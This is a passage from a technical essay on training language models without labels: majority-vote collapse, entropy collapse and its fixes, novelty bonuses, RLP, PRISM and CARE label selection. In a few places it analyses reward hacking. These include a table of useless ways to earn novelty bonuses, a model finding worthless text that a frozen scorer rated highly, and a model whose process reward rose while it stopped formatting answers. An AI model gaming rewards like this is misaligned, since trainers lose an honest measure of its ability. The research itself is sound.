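$$\beta>\frac{F'(a)}{4\,[p(1-p)]^2},$$

where $F'$ is the slope of the drift, $a$ is the size of the logits and $p$ is the probability of the favored answer. The threshold is never above 0.5, and for logits of 0.5 it is 0.44. In the simulations, no run with $\beta$ of at least 0.5 collapsed, even with 8,192 problems, and accuracy stayed at 78% for these logits.

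The bonus helped much less in a small Transformer. Without it, seven of eight runs collapsed onto one answer. Two of eight did with $\beta$ at 0.25, and none of 24 did with $\beta$ at 0.5 or more. But accuracy fell from 82% to about chance at every value of $\beta$. With the larger bonuses, the networks gave each answer about half the time, with high confidence, and followed a rule unrelated to the task. No simple feature of the input matched their answers more than 58% of the time.

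Ding attributes this to the network's other shared directions. The bonus blocks only the direction that moves every answer the same way, and once that one was blocked, another became dominant. In the starting network, the blocked direction was the strongest, at almost three times the strength of the next one, but the next one was still over 50 times as strong as the average effect of a problem on its own answer.

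The bonus was bound to leave this possibility open, as one can see by writing the mutual information between the question $X$ and the answer $Y$:

$$I(X;Y)=H(\bar p)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(p_i).$$

The bonus raises the first term, and majority voting lowers the entropies in the second. Together they reward the model for answers that carry information about which question it received, whether or not those answers are right. With ten questions, all 252 ways of answering + to five and − to the rest earn the maximum of 0.69 nats. If the correct answers are not split evenly between + and −, the bonus also pushes the model toward the wrong proportions.

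Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, reward variety within each problem instead. Their method, EVOL-RL, first takes a majority vote and then compares the written reasoning of the samples by turning each text into a vector. If $\bar s_i$ is a sample's average similarity to the others on its side of the vote and $m_i$ is its similarity to the closest other sample of all, its novelty is

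$$u_i=1-\tfrac12(\bar s_i+m_i).$$

Samples in the majority receive a reward between 0.5 (least novel) and 1 (most novel). Samples in the minority receive between −1 (least novel) and −0.5 (most novel), so even the most novel of them receives less than any sample in the majority. The method also adds a bonus for token entropy and loosens the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability.

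The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on AIME25, a competition that was not in any of the training sets. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sample, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 samples is correct. All figures are percentages.

| Training problems | Majority vote, pass@1 | Majority vote, pass@16 | EVOL-RL, pass@1 | EVOL-RL, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
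| None (starting model) | 5.5 | 30.0 | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| MATH training set | 6.8 | 28.6 | 17.5 | 39.9 |
| MATH500 | 7.2 | 29.9 | 16.1 | 41.9 |
| AIME24 | 4.6 | 18.5 | 17.1 | 42.0 |

These are large gains for a method without labels. They are consistent with the argument about information, because the base model already solved 30% of these problems at least once in 16 attempts. Variety seems to help mainly by preserving correct minority answers. Zhou and colleagues looked at problems where the majority answer was wrong and measured the share with at least one correct sample. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45% to 38% with plain majority voting but rose from 45% to 56% with EVOL-RL.

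The importance of the novelty reward depended on the training data. When the model trained on MATH500, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on AIME24 from 43.2% to 27.0%. When it trained on AIME24 itself, removing the entropy bonus did more damage than removing the novelty reward, and lowered pass@1 to 10.0%, the same as the base model.

As a side effect, the reward formula also keeps the model learning after all its samples agree. Under plain majority voting, learning stops at that point, but EVOL-RL still spreads the samples' rewards between 0.5 and 1, and GRPO's normalization turns these differences into full-sized advantages. This may be why entropy and answer length first fell and then recovered. But once the samples agree, novelty alone drives the training, much as the prediction reward did for agents that failed every attempt. Zhou and colleagues support their method with a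 theorem that a small enough variety bonus preserves every correct line of reasoning without promoting wrong ones, but the theorem assumes that the trainer knows which answers are correct. If the trainer relies on a vote instead, the same argument implies that the bonus would preserve every route to the majority answer, right or wrong.

### Entropy when a checker decides what is right

Models trained on verifiable rewards also lose variety, although the checker prevents a wrong answer from earning a reward just by being common. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training and that performance then leveled off. Across many runs, performance $R$ followed the entropy $H$ closely:

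$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.6$, for example, performance is 33% at an entropy of 1 nat, 44% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. On this account, a model improves by reducing its entropy, so it can't improve further once its entropy reaches zero.

The loss comes from tokens that are both probable and well rewarded. If an update changes the logit of each possible token $y$ by a small amount $\Delta z_y$, the entropy changes by about

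$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(y),\,\Delta z_y\big).$$

A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats. Raising the common token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.31, and raising the rare token's logit by the same amount increases it to 0.35. In practice the covariance stays mostly positive, so entropy keeps falling.

Cui and colleagues therefore restrict the updates of the few tokens with the highest covariance, either by clipping them (Clip-Cov) or by applying the KL-Cov penalty. Neither method rewards the model for being uncertain. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's own page in the training framework's documentation, gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 38.6% with GRPO, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8%,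 50.3% and 52.2%, respectively.

Later work makes entropy look like a less reliable target. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares training methods, one of which drove entropy close to zero early on and still scored 71.0% on MATH500 at 7 billion parameters. A Clip-Cov run of the same size still scored 60.8% at step 3,600, but 400 steps later its score was 0.2%, and it never recovered. Its answers grew to the maximum length, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then nearly every attempt failed, so rewards rarely differed within a group, and most updates contained no token for Clip-Cov to act on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, also reports that Clip-Cov slows collapse but does not always prevent it, and that a run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy while its accuracy fluctuated.

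Entropy also depends on details of the optimizer. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that with random rewards, the limit on lowering a token's probability tends to raise entropy, and the limit on raising it tends to lower entropy. Adjusting the two limits was enough to prevent entropy collapse and improve pass@k in mathematics training. So a trainer can restore entropy without adding a reward for useful exploration.

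### What novelty bonuses reward

Other researchers reward exploration directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists over a dozen approaches, most of them from the last two years. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage, so that uncertain tokens count for more. In small pilot experiments for *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), variants of this idea performed worse than the baseline.

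The bonus chosen after those pilots measures how improbable an answer's most surprising tokens are under a frozen reference model, and only correct answers can earn it. It raised pass@32 on a set of very hard olympiad problems to 36.0%, compared with 29.0% for the same training without the bonus and 23.0% for the starting model. A frozen scorer had worked badly for confidence rewards because the model found worthless text that scored well. Here the checker gives such text no bonus unless the answer is also correct, and freezing the reference model keeps the measure of novelty fixed as the policy changes.

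A bonus can also measure novelty in the model's internal representation of an answer. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) describes an "elliptical" version,

$$\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Sigma=I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

where $\phi$ is the answer's representation, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over earlier correct answers. If 99 earlier answers all point in one direction, another like them earns 0.1, while an answer at right angles to them earns 1.

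Adding a novelty bonus directly to the reward made results worse in that work. Training separate explorer models with the bonus worked better. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 45.6% to 48.9% with RND as the measure of novelty, and to 48.1% with the elliptical bonus. But four times as much ordinary training, with no novelty bonus, raised accuracy to 47.3%, about half of the gain with RND.

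For agents that search for information, the bonus can depend on what they find. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave an agent an extra reward when it retrieved a set of pages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The trained agent solved four problems that the base model could not, but it could no longer solve three that the base model could. Training on task success alone gave a larger net gain. The base model already searched in 40 to 45 different ways per problem, so the bonus could add little.

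Viteri and colleagues show that bonuses for varied actions and states, like those for rare observations, can reward an agent for randomness it already understands. The bonuses for language models have similar weaknesses. The right-hand column below lists failures that the definitions make possible, not ones that anyone has reported.

| What earns the bonus | Where | A useless way to earn it |
|---|---|---|
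| Uncertainty about the next token | Cheng and colleagues | Wavering between two synonyms |
| Reasoning unlike that of the other samples | Zhou and colleagues | Adding a different irrelevant remark each time |
| Tokens that a frozen model finds improbable | *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* | Putting rare words into an ordinary solution |
| A representation unlike earlier ones | *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* | Switching to an unusual format |
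| A new set of retrieved pages | *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* | Retrieving an irrelevant page |

Rewarding only correct answers limits the damage, because the model must still solve the problem. This safeguard is unavailable when answers can't be checked. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds a closely related representation bonus in such a setting, with a weight of 0.1, and relies on its main reward, which comes from comparing answers, to filter out useless novelty. *CURIO* (2026) combines feedback from an evaluator with a bonus for hard-to-predict changes in the model's representation, which resembles the reward in the noisy television example. It cautions that "novel" in its method means hard to predict, not necessarily new in content.

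### Letting evidence in

The other way to escape the limit is to give the model independent evidence to learn from. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on such evidence. Ordinary text is one plentiful source of it. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason before predicting the next token of a real text, and rewarded it when the prediction was correct.

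Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, made the reward a matter of degree. The model reads part of a text, writes a chain of reasoning $c$, and then predicts the next token $x_t$. Its reward is

$$r(c)=\ln p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\ln\bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\bar p$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If reasoning raises the probability of the real token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92 nats. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. Averaged over real text, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy.

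The chain of reasoning can only work out what the context and the weights already imply about the next token. It adds no new information, for the same reason that a sampled answer adds none about the truth. This is the learning by computing that the earlier objection described, but here someone else wrote the token that decides the reward. The text is also fixed in advance, so the model cannot choose a more predictable one.

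Hatamizadeh and colleagues let the copy lag behind the model partly to prevent reward hacking. But in the algorithm as they write it, the copy has no effect on learning. It gives the same value for every chain sampled at a given position, so that value cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward to compute the advantage. Training therefore favors whichever chain best predicts the real token, even if all of them do worse than no reasoning. The algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, so tiny differences between chains lead to tiny updates.

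For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, average accuracy on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same text. After identical further training, the averages were 42.5% and 39.9%, respectively. A 12-billion-parameter model's average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%, but its score on one set of competition problems fell from 70.6% to 57.2%.

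A separate model can also supply evidence. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which reasons about each step of a solution and can run code to check it. The paper first compared how well different scores separated right from wrong solutions by an untrained Qwen2.5-3B. Its test statistics imply that a randomly chosen correct solution outscored a wrong one 89% of the time with the process reward but only 44% with self-certainty, slightly worse than chance.

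They then trained models for about six passes through the data, far longer than Zhao and colleagues' self-certainty runs. PRISM normalizes the process reward and self-certainty separately and adds the resulting advantages. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward | 3B: GSM8K | 3B: MATH500 | 3B: Minerva | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: MATH500 | 7B: Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.6 | 57.8 | 9.6 | 57.1 | 61.4 | 12.1 |
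| Correct answers | 84.6 | 67.2 | 25.7 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 34.2 |
| Self-certainty | 1.1 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 46.6 | 69.8 | 36.8 |
| Process reward | 74.6 | 62.0 | 0.4 | 51.4 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| Both (PRISM) | 82.3 | 63.6 | 29.4 | 84.3 | 73.2 | 37.9 |

Self-certainty alone ruined the smaller model, even with a KL penalty of 0.005. The process reward alone was also unstable. During training, the model stopped putting its final answer in the box that the grading program looks for, so measured accuracy dropped suddenly while the process reward kept rising. Self-certainty kept the model using the expected format, and the process reward kept it from becoming too confident.

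PRISM still depends on labels indirectly, since its process reward model had to learn to judge mathematics from somewhere. Ghimire and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be no better than that model. If the reward model overlooks a kind of mistake, training may well teach that mistake.

### Buying labels where the vote is wrong

A trainer who can get correct answers to only a few questions has to choose which questions those will be. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first tested what causes the collapse under majority voting. Training became stable when they removed the problems on which the vote was wrong, so the wrong votes were the main cause.

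They measure a label's value by how much it would change the advantages. If $A$ is the list of advantages computed from the correct answer and $\tilde A$ is the list computed from the vote, the corrective advantage gap is the length of their difference, $\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert$. The table shows this calculation for eight samples when the correct answer is 15.

| Samples | Result of the vote | Gap |
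|---|---|---|
| Five say 15, three say 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Seven say 12, one says 15 | 12 | 5.66 |
| Five say 12, two say 15, one says 9 | 12 | 5.28 |
| Five say 12, three say 9 | 12 | 2.83 |
| All eight say 12 | 12 | 0 |

A label is most useful when the model sometimes gives the right answer but gives a wrong one more often. If seven of eight samples wrongly give 12 and the eighth is correct, the model seems fairly sure. The expected information gain calculated from its own beliefs is therefore lower than for a question where its samples are evenly split. Choosing questions by this measure can steer labels away from the model's mistakes.

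The trainer cannot calculate the gap without the label. Wang and colleagues therefore train two small classifiers on features such as answer counts, response lengths and the model's internal states. One estimates whether the vote is reliable, and the other predicts the gap when it isn't. The method, called CARE, keeps the reliable votes, gets labels for the problems with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest. With labels for 20% of the problems, it consistently beat plain majority voting in mathematics and logic and came much closer to the performance of training with every label.

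Having some labels was not enough to prevent collapse. In a preliminary comparison, choosing problems by the true gap gave the largest gains, while training still collapsed with problems chosen at random or by the spread of answers. The comparison favored the gap, because calculating it requires the correct answers to all the problems, but it does show that a little outside evidence can fail if it covers the wrong problems.

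### When the resolutions carry over

Rewarding a language model for gaining information helps when the result depends on something its weights do not determine, such as real text, a reference answer or a judge with different weaknesses. A self-check can also help for a while if it makes different mistakes from the first guess. If the information term is zero in a loop, increasing its coefficient has no effect.

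The model must also be unable to earn the reward by making its observations easy to predict. RLP meets this condition because the model can't choose the text it predicts. The household agents rewarded for prediction had a real environment to learn from but still collapsed, because they could choose to stand still.

Exploration bonuses can also help language models, but they are more useful alongside a check on correctness than in place of one, because they can keep alternatives available but don't identify which are right. When Zhou and colleagues used the three parts of EVOL-RL in GRPO training with correct answers, pass@1 on AIME24 rose by 8.5 points and pass@16 by 12.7 compared with standard GRPO.

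Timing also matters, as the last row of the table of gaps implies. When all eight samples give the same wrong answer, they get equal rewards, so the model learns nothing even if they are scored against the correct label. Evidence therefore has to arrive before the vote becomes unanimous, or a bonus has to keep the samples from all agreeing.
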